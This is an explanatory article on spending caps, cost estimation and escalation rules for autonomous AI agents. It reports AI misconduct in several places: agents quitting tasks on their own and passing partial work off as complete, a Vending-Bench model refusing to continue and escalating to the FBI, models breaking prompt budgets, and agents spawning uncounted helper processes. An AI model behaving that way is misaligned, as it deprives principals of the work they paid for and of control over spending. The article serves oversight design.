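# Spending limits, cost budgets and escalation thresholds for autonomous AI agents

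## What an AI agent can spend, and the two ways a costly task goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results with little supervision. Its tools may include a search engine, a code editor, an email account or a payment card. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, who may change its instructions or limits. Agents cost money while they work, sometimes far more than the principal expected. When that happens, the agent can continue, stop, or escalate by referring the decision to a person. Spending limits, cost budgets and escalation thresholds are rules that determine in advance which of these it should do.

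### How the costs arise

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest kind of agent as a loop. The model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Model providers bill by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Every step therefore costs money, even if it achieves nothing.

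Later steps also tend to cost more than early ones, because the model rereads the record at every step. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 11,000 at the tenth, and 65,000 across the first ten. In a hundred steps it reads 5.15 million, about eighty times as much for ten times as many steps. (With instructions of length *s* and *a* tokens added per step, the model reads *Ns* + *aN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens in *N* steps, and the second term grows with the square of *N*.) Developers can limit this by trimming the record. Backlund and Petersson's agent was given only the last 30,000 tokens of its history in most experiments, but most runs still consumed around 25 million.

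The running cost of an AI agent is the cost of operating it, which consists of tokens, computing time and paid tool calls. The agent can also spend money on purchases, bookings or rented servers, and this is the committed cost.

One example of running cost is the fees paid to a model's provider for a test in which the model manages a simulated shop for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts these fees at $104 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An example of committed cost comes from a real kiosk that Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal let a Claude agent run in the newspaper's offices, with a starting balance of $1,000. The agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being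 Told to Maximize Profits* blames these purchases for the venture's financial ruin. Ordering a games console need not use more tokens than ordering a crate of cola, so a token limit alone would have done little to prevent the kiosk's losses.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between internal and external budgets. Its internal budget counts the fresh tokens of each turn, so it is somewhat narrower than running cost, which also includes the provider's charges for re-reading earlier tokens. Its external budget can cover several resources at once. In the paper's warehouse simulation, the agent commits money, weeks and storage space together, and these can conflict because more stock raises revenue but takes up storage space.

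Running costs build up in small amounts, and the principal can usually stop them between steps. A committed cost can arrive all at once, and the seller may not accept a return.

### Spending too much, and giving up without asking

Runaway spending is spending that either continues without useful progress or exceeds what the principal would have accepted. Examples include an agent stuck on the same error for six hours and one that works steadily towards a result the principal would not have bought at that price. A large bill is not runaway spending if the principal is content to pay it.

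In the opposite failure, unilateral abandonment, the agent ends or shrinks a task because of cost without asking the principal. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to search 400 supplier contracts for a certain clause and expects to pay about $50. After 90 contracts the agent has spent $45, and at that rate the whole job will cost $200. If the agent carries on without asking and the company would have refused to pay $200, the result is runaway spending. Stopping at 90 contracts and reporting that the rest would have been too expensive is unilateral abandonment, since the company might gladly have paid.

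The second failure is probably worse when the unfinished work looks complete. Suppose the agent checks 90 of 400 contracts, writes a summary and calls the review done. If it had openly refused to finish, the company would know that work remained and could restart it. Instead, the company sees a normal-looking document and a small bill, and may rely for months on a review that skipped 310 contracts.

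A pause is not abandonment if the agent asks and then waits. What makes stopping a failure is that the agent took a decision that belonged to somebody else. Limits can produce a similar loss from outside: a false abort is the stopping of a run that would have succeeded, and an overly tight limit will cause it as surely as a timid agent will. Any remedy for runaway spending has to answer for the false aborts it brings. (A company's total AI bill can also exceed its plan because many people put many agents to legitimate use, which is a different problem.)

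### What the record of overruns contains

Runaway spending has at least been documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 across 21 open-source projects, nearly all of them frameworks and tools for building or running agents. Khan, an independent researcher, used GitHub, where many such projects keep their code and a public list of reported problems. To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and either a budget or token-limit option or a problem report whose title mentioned a cost overrun. Khan searched the projects' problem lists for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

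Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates found in the search. Each had to contain a stated loss or multiplication of tokens, a specific mechanism, or an acknowledgement of the problem from the project's maintainers. The 63 confirmed incidents are those in which a user reported a reproducible overrun. The other 47 are supporting material: 28 admissions by maintainers that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such controls, and 5 borderline cases.

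A second person relabelled the reports without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports the count of 63 incidents only indirectly, because the labels sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Khan describes the split into 63 incidents and 47 others as a coarser editorial grouping, which a simple filter on the published labels cannot reproduce.

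Khan sorts the mechanisms into eight groups, with counts that cover all 110 entries, not only the 63 incidents. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which a step fails and the agent keeps trying, with every attempt costing money. Another 22 entries involve unseen costs, where the people running the agent didn't have an accurate view of what it was using. Growing context, the accumulating record described above, accounts for 13, and the growth can be abrupt. In one entry, a single image encoded as text overflowed the available context 31 times over. In another, a component meant to track the agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in one call. Problems with stored data account for another 13 entries, and missing spending controls for 12. Agents that spawn other agents account for 11. Each new agent runs its own loop, and several agents sharing one budget can all check the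 balance before any of them has recorded what it spent.

The largest documented loss is about $2,150, reported by one user, and it makes up most of the catalogue's monetary total. Another user reported losing $235 over four days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These sums are unpleasant for an individual, but they don't show how much a company might lose. Companies have little reason to post their losses on a public problem list.

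Khan also found that maintainers often fixed reported bugs within a day or two, but found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. The cases came from complaints, and an overrun that a limit stopped in time would probably not have led to one, so this finding doesn't show that prevention never works.

The catalogue has other limits, most of which Khan acknowledges. It is a preprint by a single author. Khan chose the projects partly because they showed signs of budget trouble, so the catalogue shows that such overruns recur across independently built software, but not how often they happen. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12, though only one person classified those reports. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent. In the main catalogue,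 the two raters agreed only moderately on which mechanism caused each case (kappa 0.44), so the ranking of mechanisms is a rough guide.

A search for words like "runaway" will also miss the opposite failure, in which an agent quits early, because users seldom file complaints about the small bill that results.

### A simulated shop that closed itself

The best-known case of an agent giving up comes from a simulation. In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson at the testing company Andon Labs gave models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to order stock by email, have it loaded into the machine, set prices and collect the takings. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs, compared with $844.05 for the one human who tried. However, its shortest run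 lasted about 18 simulated days.

In that run the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the condition for failure as ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days without paying the fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team, and then gave formal notice that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, the model reported the charges as unauthorised, then addressed a complaint of financial crime to the FBI. An automatic message told it to continue, and it refused: "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter." By its own tally, it had lost $24 to the fees and had $476 left. Backlund and Petersson point out that a human could have recovered fully by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again later.

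The run clearly shows abandonment, but it is an imperfect example of abandonment over cost because the trouble began with a mistake about a delivery. A run by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fits the definition better, since the model gave up while describing itself as down to its last few dollars, with about half its starting money still in the account. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up prematurely in one run. It declared its business a failure early on, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the delivery email, restocked and made some sales.

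None of these models had a principal to ask. The only reply they got was an automatic prompt to keep going, so we can't tell from the Sonnet run whether the model would have asked a real owner.

In Andon Labs' successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but it now has to last a full simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 leaderboard with an average closing balance of $15,514.70, and GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of the decline that Backlund and Petersson saw in 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, well above both averages. The scores are averages over five or six runs, so a good score does not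 rule out an occasional collapse.

Agents can also still be too cautious. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. The model recognised the test, suspected that its trading partners were fake, and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It is hard to say how far the suspicion caused the small orders. The instructions in the successor test also tell the agent that its company will provide no further help, so a high score is evidence of persistence and business sense, but not of whether a model asks for help when it should.

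### Why the principal decides in advance

Whether a task costs too much depends on what the result is worth and what else the money could do. A $200 contract review is well worth the money just before a lawsuit, but not as routine tidying. The agent often has only the task description, while the principal, whose money it is, knows which case applies or at least has the standing to decide.

An agent can also misjudge its own position mid-task. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with half its money left, while Lin and colleagues found that newer models made the opposite mistake and kept spending on tasks unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user. A general instruction to be thrifty or to persevere is therefore likely to reduce one error while making the other more common.

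A principal who sets spending rules in advance does so with the least information. Nobody knows before the work starts that half the contracts are illegible scans. This is a stronger reason to leave the first figure open to revision than to do without rules, because a rule can also set when the agent must go back to the principal, who then decides with everything the agent has learned. Going back causes some delay and requires someone to be available to answer.

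Three rules divide the work between them.

| Rule | What it measures | When it acts | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Total spending on the task | When spending reaches the limit, or the next charge would pass it | Software or a payment system blocks further spending; only the principal can raise the limit |
| Approval threshold | The cost of a single action | Before the agent takes an action above the set amount | The principal, or a person the principal has named |
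| Check-in trigger | Projected total cost against the original estimate | During the task, when the projected overrun reaches a set size | The principal, after the agent reports and asks |

The hard cap in the first row is enforced outside the model, unlike an advisory budget, which the model is only told about and asked to respect. The projected total cost in the third row is the metered spending so far plus the current estimate of the remaining cost, which can be badly wrong.

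In the contract review, suppose the company sets a hard cap of $150, an approval threshold of $25 and a check-in trigger at $75, which is 50 per cent over its $50 estimate. After 90 contracts the agent has spent $45 and expects the remaining 310 to cost $155. The projected total is $200, so it has to report and ask. A careful agent would have predicted the overrun much earlier. With only the hard cap, the agent would have stopped at $150 after the 300th contract, with a quarter of the job undone. The approval threshold applies only if the agent wants to buy something, such as a $30 licence for software that reads scans. The check-in depends on the company's original estimate, and if that had been $200, the same projection would not have triggered it.

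## Estimating the cost of a task before the agent starts

The check-in trigger in the contract review was based on an estimate of $50, but the job was heading for $200. Mistakes of that size are easy to make because an agent's costs vary a great deal between tasks, vary somewhat less between attempts at the same task, and rise faster than the number of steps. *TokenCast* (2026) and Lin and colleagues' BAGEN cover software that revises a forecast while the agent works, but anyone setting a limit in advance needs an estimate before the first step.

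### How much the cost varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that each require fixing a reported fault in a real software project. Each model tried each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. All the runs used the same harness, OpenHands, which is the software that runs the agent's loop and supplies its tools. The models included Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all eight predate GPT-6.

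On average, the most expensive problem used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. Repeated runs of the same problem differed less. Averaged over the 500 problems, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The paper's abstract reports differences of up to 30 times between runs of the same task, but that is the most extreme case. A principal should routinely expect a twofold difference, and limits exist to stop rare accidents like the thirtyfold one.

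A second experiment supports the twofold figure. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, on five of the same problems, repeating every combination of task description and thinking effort 15 times. The typical spread in cost was a factor of 1.34 either way. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest and almost never 30 times as much, so costs must vary far more on some problems than on others. Bai and colleagues did find that expensive problems also varied more between runs.

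Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, but did not rise further in the more expensive runs. In those runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably recognize problems they can't solve.

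### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

The cost of a run depends mostly on its number of steps, which is hard to predict. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents and found that the number of steps explained 84 per cent of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), against 4 per cent for the average size of the tool results. Kumar points out that some of this is automatic, because the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same task with the same settings took anywhere from 7 to 18 steps.

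The growth follows from the re-reading described earlier. If each step adds *a* tokens, the model reads about *aN*²/2 tokens over *N* steps when *N* is large. Over half as many steps, it reads about *aN*²/8, a quarter of that total. In the earlier 100-step example, the model reads 1.325 million of the 5.15 million tokens, or 26 per cent, in the first 50 steps. Doubling the bill after half the steps therefore gives about half the true cost, while an estimate based on half the true number of steps gives only about a quarter of it.

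Caching reduces this cost because the provider stores the work the model has already done on a piece of text and charges less when the model reads that text again. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, re-reading stored text costs a twentieth of the normal input price, while storing new text for five minutes costs a quarter more than normal. At the normal input price of $4 per million tokens, the 100-step example costs $20.60 without caching and about $1.51 with it, not counting the charge for the text the model writes.

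Caching also changes how the cost grows. The charge for new text rises in proportion to the number of steps, while the charge for re-reading still rises with the square of the steps but is much smaller. In the example, the first 50 steps now cost 51 cents, a third of the total instead of a quarter. In long runs, re-reading again makes up most of the cost, and 200 steps would cost $5.02. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in two collections of runs. As the accumulated text grew, re-reading's share of the cost rose from 13 to 53 per cent in one collection and from 30 to 73 per cent in the other.

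In Kumar's 600 runs, cost rose with the number of steps to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice the steps cost about 2.3 times as much, compared with four times if cost had risen with the square. The increase was smaller partly because of caching and partly because longer runs tended to have smaller tool results. The corpus also left out runs that hit a step limit, which are the ones a principal would most want to know about.

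Multiplying a token count by the normal input price therefore overestimates the cost. Kumar puts the error at a factor of about seven when caching works almost perfectly, four when it works 90 per cent as well, and 1.45 at 50 per cent. Caching can fail for several ordinary reasons. *Context Has a Price* (2026) explains that changing an early part of the text means paying the uncached price for everything after it. Research tools that rearrange their material at every step may reuse 1 per cent of it or less, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). Trimming the record, as Backlund and Petersson did, stops the squared growth but probably loses much of the caching discount.

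Waiting also costs money. According to Anthropic's cost guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, the stored text lasts five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token. If an agent stops to ask its principal a question and the answer takes ten minutes, the model has to process the whole history again. For a history of 100,000 tokens at the Opus 5.5 prices, that costs 50 cents, compared with 2 cents to read it from the cache. This is a small amount, but an estimate should include it if the rules will make the agent wait often.

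### The agent's guess, a person's guess and the record

The simplest way to estimate a task's cost is to ask the agent. Bai and colleagues tested this by letting each model use its usual tools to inspect the project and run the existing tests. The model then had to submit a forecast of its token use, broken down by stage, instead of a repair. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it for output tokens, the ones the model writes.

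Every model also underestimated its token use, especially its input tokens. The instructions contained one worked example, which might have lowered the estimates, so Bai and colleagues tried removing it. Without it, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions consistently. Their estimates were even further below actual use, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

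For most models, forecasting the cost of a task cost less than half as much as the task itself. The figure was 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 6 per cent for GPT-5.2. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task.

If an agent consistently underestimates costs, a principal could use past bills to calculate a multiplier that corrects its estimates. But that won't fix a weak correlation between estimates and actual costs, so the agent's estimate is better for flagging tasks that may be expensive than for setting a budget. Bai and colleagues propose a similar use, in which a high forecast triggers a warning or a request for approval before the run begins. Newer models may forecast better, but a principal should check their forecasts against real bills before relying on them.

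There is less evidence about how well people predict a task's cost. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with agents' token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1 per cent of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. The experts were estimating human working time, though, and someone who has watched an agent work for a few months might predict its costs better. People also know things that aren't in any record, such as that half of this month's contracts are scans.

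The estimate should start from the recorded costs of similar past runs. These already include the retries, dead ends and failed caching that forecasters tend to forget. Unlike a single guess, they also show how often runs are expensive, which matters more for setting a limit than the cost of a typical run. The person's knowledge and the agent's guess can then move the estimate up or down.

One of Smékal's results seems to count against this. Forecasts of each of the five tasks' costs from the other four missed by a median of 161 per cent, and their correlation with actual costs was only 0.08. As Smékal describes the method, however, the forecasts used the other tasks only to see which settings were relatively expensive, and ignored how much those tasks had cost, which is the most useful information in a record. A rough recalculation from the published median costs, using the average of the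 other four tasks on a logarithmic scale, gives a median miss of about 75 per cent. That is still poor, but five tasks are a very small record, and their costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16.

Past runs therefore have to resemble the new one in more than subject. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Park and colleagues found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could easily cost twice as much as a bare harness with the same model, for about the same accuracy. In Smékal's tests, raising the thinking effort from lowest to highest multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the task. Replacing a full task description with a short statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by 30 per cent on average, and by 115 per cent on one task. A useful record includes the model, the harness, the effort setting and the kind of instructions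 alongside each bill.

The record of past runs should also mark those that a spending limit stopped, because their cost is only a minimum for what the task would have cost. If a company has always stopped its agents at $10, no bill in its files will exceed $10, and $10 will look like a generous limit. A small record can also miss expensive runs. With 20 past runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them reached the cost that one run in twenty exceeds.

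### When there are no past runs

When a task has no cost record, the best way to estimate its cost is to try it. In Smékal's experiment, a single trial run costing about 11 cents cut the median error to 36 per cent and raised the correlation to 0.72. Ten trials still left an error of 25 per cent. After one trial, a budget of 1.9 times the forecast covered the actual cost in 90 per cent of cases. The trial was a complete run of the task at the lowest effort, so this method suits work that will recur or that the principal may want to repeat at a higher effort. With a one-off job, the trial would finish the work before producing an estimate.

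If a task divides into parts, running the agent on a sample of them gives an estimate of the total cost. The contract review cost about 50 cents per contract, so a trial of ten would have cost $5 and given an estimate of $200 for the whole job before anyone settled on $50. A random sample is safer, since the first ten contracts in the folder may be the short ones. The agent should also start each batch with a fresh record, or the growing history will make later contracts more expensive than the sample.

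When a job can't be divided, the principal has to estimate its cost from a guess at the number of steps. A low and a high guess show the uncertainty better than a single guess in the middle. At the prices used above, 50 steps cost 51 cents and 200 steps cost $5.02, so a fourfold range in steps becomes about a tenfold range in cost. The first limit should be easy to revise, and figures from the first few bills should soon replace the guess. *JOVE* (2026), a system for planning work across several models, automates something similar for individual model calls. It gives each model a baseline cost for when there is little or no history, and estimates from past calls by giving more weight to those that resemble the new one.

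Published averages are a weak guide to the cost of a single task. Anthropic's cost guide gives an average of about $13 per developer per active day for companies using Claude Code, with 90 per cent of users below $30. That may help a manager plan a department's bill, but a developer can run one task in a day or thirty. The guide recommends starting with a small pilot group.

All these methods estimate running costs. For committed costs, the principal can often look up the price or get a quote, but the number of purchases the task will need is uncertain.

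### An example workload, and why the average is a bad limit

Suppose an agent handles many tasks of one kind, and the cost of a run, if nobody stops it, follows a lognormal distribution with a median of $4 and a log standard deviation of 1. This means the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, so a run is as likely to cost more than twice the median as less than half of it. About two-thirds of runs cost between $1.47 and $10.87, which is the median divided or multiplied by 2.72. The rest include a long tail of expensive runs.

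The tail raises the mean above the median. For a lognormal distribution with median *m* and log standard deviation *σ*, the mean is *m* × exp(*σ*²/2), or $6.59 here. Each percentile is *m* × exp(*zσ*), where *z* is the standard normal value for that percentile, such as 1.28 for the 90th.

| Limit set at | Amount | Runs that would cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $4.00 | 50% |
| Mean | $6.59 | 31% |
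| Twice the mean | $13.19 | 12% |
| 90th percentile | $14.41 | 10% |
| 95th percentile | $20.72 | 5% |
| 99th percentile | $40.96 | 1% |

The mean is the right figure for planning the total bill, since a hundred such tasks will cost about $659 even though the typical one costs $4. If the mean were also the limit on each run, it would stop nearly a third of them, including many that would have succeeded. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs on a problem did not do markedly worse than the cheaper ones.

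In Smékal's experiment, runs originally had a limit of 60 steps, above the tasks' median lengths of 12 to 38 steps. The limit stopped 112 runs, and 108 of those completed successfully when Smékal ran them again with a limit of 120. The original limit had affected runs with sparse instructions most, because they took more steps.

Costs in real use often vary more than in the example. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work, and priced them at the providers' published rates. A single request cost $0.33 at the median and $1.01 on average, and one in a hundred cost more than $9.33. A lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of about 1.5 fits these figures well and predicts a mean of $1.02. Whole sessions, which can contain many requests, varied far more. Their median cost was $0.61,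 their mean was $9.70, and one in a hundred cost over $178. These figures correspond to a log standard deviation of about 2.4.

Costs are also skewed outside everyday programming. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for agents that help run industrial equipment. The most expensive tenth of runs used 42.5 per cent of the tokens, compared with 39 per cent in the example workload. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares 90 combinations of model, harness and test, and the mean was above the median in 89 of them. In one combination, the most expensive 5 per cent of runs used about 83 per cent of the tokens, and failed attempts used almost all of that combination's tokens.

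How far the limit should be above the typical cost depends on the workload. In the example, the 95th percentile is about five times the median. It would be about twelve times the median if costs had the same spread as Zhu and colleagues' single requests, and about fifty times if they had the same spread as their whole sessions.

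## Setting a hard spending cap and enforcing it

A hard cap well above the typical cost avoids most false aborts, but it lets a stuck agent waste more money before it stops. The right cap depends on what a finished task is worth and on how many runs would never finish.

### How high the cap should be

Suppose the cap is $20 and the principal is considering raising it to $21. The extra dollar helps only the runs that would finish while spending it. The software can't distinguish those runs from the rest, so every run that reaches $20 may spend the extra dollar, including one that keeps repeating the same error. The average gain per run started is the chance that a run finishes between $20 and $21 times the value of the task. The average cost is one dollar times the share of runs still going at $20. The principal should keep raising the cap as long as the gain exceeds the cost.

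In symbols, let *V* be the value of a finished task and *p* the share of runs stuck in endless loops. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of the other runs that would finish for *c* dollars or less, and *f*(*c*) the rate at which *F* rises per extra dollar. The share of all runs still going at *c* is then *S*(*c*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*(*c*)). With a cap of *c*, the average value per run is *V*(1 − *p*)*F*(*c*). The average cost per run is the area under *S* from 0 to *c*, because only the runs still going spend each successive dollar. Value minus cost is greatest where *V*(1 − *p*)*f*(*c*) = *S*(*c*), which is the rule stated earlier.

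Suppose that the example workload from the previous section has a median cost *m* of $4 and a log standard deviation *σ* of 1, that a finished task is worth $60, and that 2 per cent of runs are endless loops. The best cap is then about $45, where the expected gain from raising the cap by a dollar equals the expected cost. The lognormal density is *f*(*c*) = *φ*(*z*)/(*σc*), where *z* = ln(*c*/*m*)/*σ* and *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve. At $45, *z* is ln(45/4) = 2.42, *φ*(*z*) is 0.0213, and *f* is 0.0213/45 = 0.00047. Raising the cap by a dollar therefore gains $60 × 0.98 × 0.00047, or 2.8 cents per run. The share of runs still going at the cap is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.008 = 0.028, so the increase also costs 2.8 cents per run.

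If 10 per cent of runs are loops, the gain and cost balance at a lower cap, just above $27. At $27, *z* is 1.91 and *f* is 0.00239, so the gain is $60 × 0.90 × 0.00239, or 12.9 cents. The share of runs still going is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.028 = 0.125, so the cost is 12.5 cents.

| Cap | Gain from the next dollar, 2% loops | Cost, 2% loops | Gain from the next dollar, 10% loops | Cost, 10% loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
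| $20 | 32.1¢ | 7.3¢ | 29.5¢ | 14.8¢ |
| $27 | 14.0¢ | 4.8¢ | 12.9¢ | 12.5¢ |
| $30 | 10.3¢ | 4.2¢ | 9.4¢ | 12.0¢ |
| $45 | 2.8¢ | 2.8¢ | 2.6¢ | 10.7¢ |
| $60 | 1.0¢ | 2.3¢ | 0.9¢ | 10.3¢ |

(The cost also exceeds the gain during the first 20 cents, when hardly any run has had time to finish. The cap belongs at the later crossing.)

A $45 cap stops 0.8 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, and a $27 cap stops 2.8 per cent. Loops are the main reason to cap this workload. Without them, the same rule would set the cap at about $265, which almost no run would reach.

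The cap doesn't need to be exact. When 2 per cent of runs loop, any cap between $30 and $60 comes within 40 cents per run of the best result, and a $100 cap falls only about 80 cents short. A cap at the mean cost of $6.59 falls about $14.60 per run short, because it stops many runs that would have produced something worth $60. When a task is worth far more than it usually costs, it's therefore safer to set the cap too high than too low.

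The estimate of how many runs loop has to come from past runs, and a small sample can miss loops as easily as it can miss expensive runs. If 2 per cent of runs loop, there is a 36 per cent chance that a sample of fifty includes none. A run that an earlier cap stopped could have been a loop or a slow success, so someone has to check what it was doing.

The calculation also treats an unfinished task as worthless, which suits a software repair that either works or doesn't. Stopping loses less when partial work has some value, as with half a contract review, or when the agent pauses at the cap and the principal can let it resume. In both cases, the best cap is lower.

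### Why a limit in the prompt is not a cap

A spending limit is easiest to write in the prompt, but there it is only advisory. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such a limit on agents bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property. The prompt told the buyer its budget and instructed it to accept only deals within it, but no software outside the model enforced the limit. Nine models bargained with one another as buyers and sellers, with budgets ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale price.

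No buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Across all budgets, the violation rate ranged from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini just under 3 per cent. (The paper's text also gives GPT-3.5 a rate above 10 per cent, but its results table gives 6.25.) These averages include budgets that were easy to keep, so they understate the risk when budgets are tight. However, another model read the conversations to decide whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, and some of the rarer violations may be its misreadings.

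*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) used the same measure on five models, mostly of similar age, with prompts that also assigned an emotion to most of the agents. The rates look better, from 0.35 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 1.80 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. However, the paper's formula divides violations by all negotiations, while its text refers to accepted deals. DeepSeek-R1 closed a deal in only about 9 per cent of its negotiations, so if the rates follow the formula, about a fifth of its deals were over budget.

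Newer models are more reliable. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a price limit and had each negotiate 1,800 times against a programmed opponent. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no critical violations, which cover breaking the price limit and making invalid moves. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, at 2.06 per cent. Each model also faced 600 negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to a deal in one of these, and no other model agreed to any. A model with no violations in 1,800 negotiations could still have a true violation rate of about one in 600, which matters to a company whose agents make thousands of purchases.

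Whether an agent keeps to a limit can depend as much on the situation as on the model. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models broke a limit on their holdings at rates from 2 to 94 per cent in one setting, but none broke it in another.

Token budgets are probably harder for a model to keep than price limits, because it has to plan its own work instead of comparing two numbers. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a small 9-billion-parameter model stayed within its stated token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Training that rewarded success within the budget raised that share, but such training doesn't block the next call when the model misjudges its budget.

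Telling the agent its limit can also make it spend more. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested three models on 72 tasks that an agent can solve with cheap evidence, and all three spent more as the budget grew. In the negotiations, buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard, and some paid more than the retail price after revealing their budget to the seller. It may therefore be better for a principal to tell the agent only the estimated cost and have software enforce the much higher cap.

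### Where software can enforce the cap

Software can refuse a charge at several points between the agent and the money. Each point covers some kinds of spending and misses others.

| Where the limit is | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing by force | Any charge the model makes anyway |
| Agent's own code | Model calls and tool calls that pass through that code | Spending by other programs, or by an agent that can change the code |
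| Gateway in front of the model | All model calls sent through the gateway | Purchases, and calls sent straight to the provider |
| Model provider's account | All model calls on the account, from any program | Purchases, and calls to other providers |
| Wallet or card | Payments from that wallet or card | Model bills and purchases charged elsewhere |

A limit in the agent's own code is the simplest to build, because the harness already handles every step. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the harness stopped each run at 5 million tokens, and many runs reached that limit. Some agents produced much better solutions without the cap, so it had made some results worse. Even then, the agents generally did worse than the underlying model did on its own.

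A spending limit that relies on a counter inside one program only covers model calls that go through that counter. If the agent can run commands on the same computer, it may start a second program whose calls aren't counted. It can do this without any bad intention, since starting a helper program is an ordinary way to get work done. The count also doesn't include spending by copies of the agent on other machines.

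A gateway is a separate service that passes the agent's requests to the model provider. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* (2026), the documentation for one such gateway, describes a spending limit and a lower warning threshold. When an agent's spending for the day, week or month reaches the limit, the gateway rejects the agent's next request. At the warning threshold, the gateway adds a notice to its responses and records a warning but still lets requests through, so a principal who sets only the warning threshold has not capped the agent's spending.

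Even with the blocking limit, the gateway lets a request through if it can't read the budget or the current spending. This keeps agents working during a fault but leaves spending uncapped until somebody repairs it. When the gateway does reject a request, the rejection has the same format as a provider's ordinary message that requests are coming too fast. Many programs respond to that message by waiting and trying again, so an agent that has used up its budget may just look slow. The agent's code should check the message text, which includes the budget's name and reset time.

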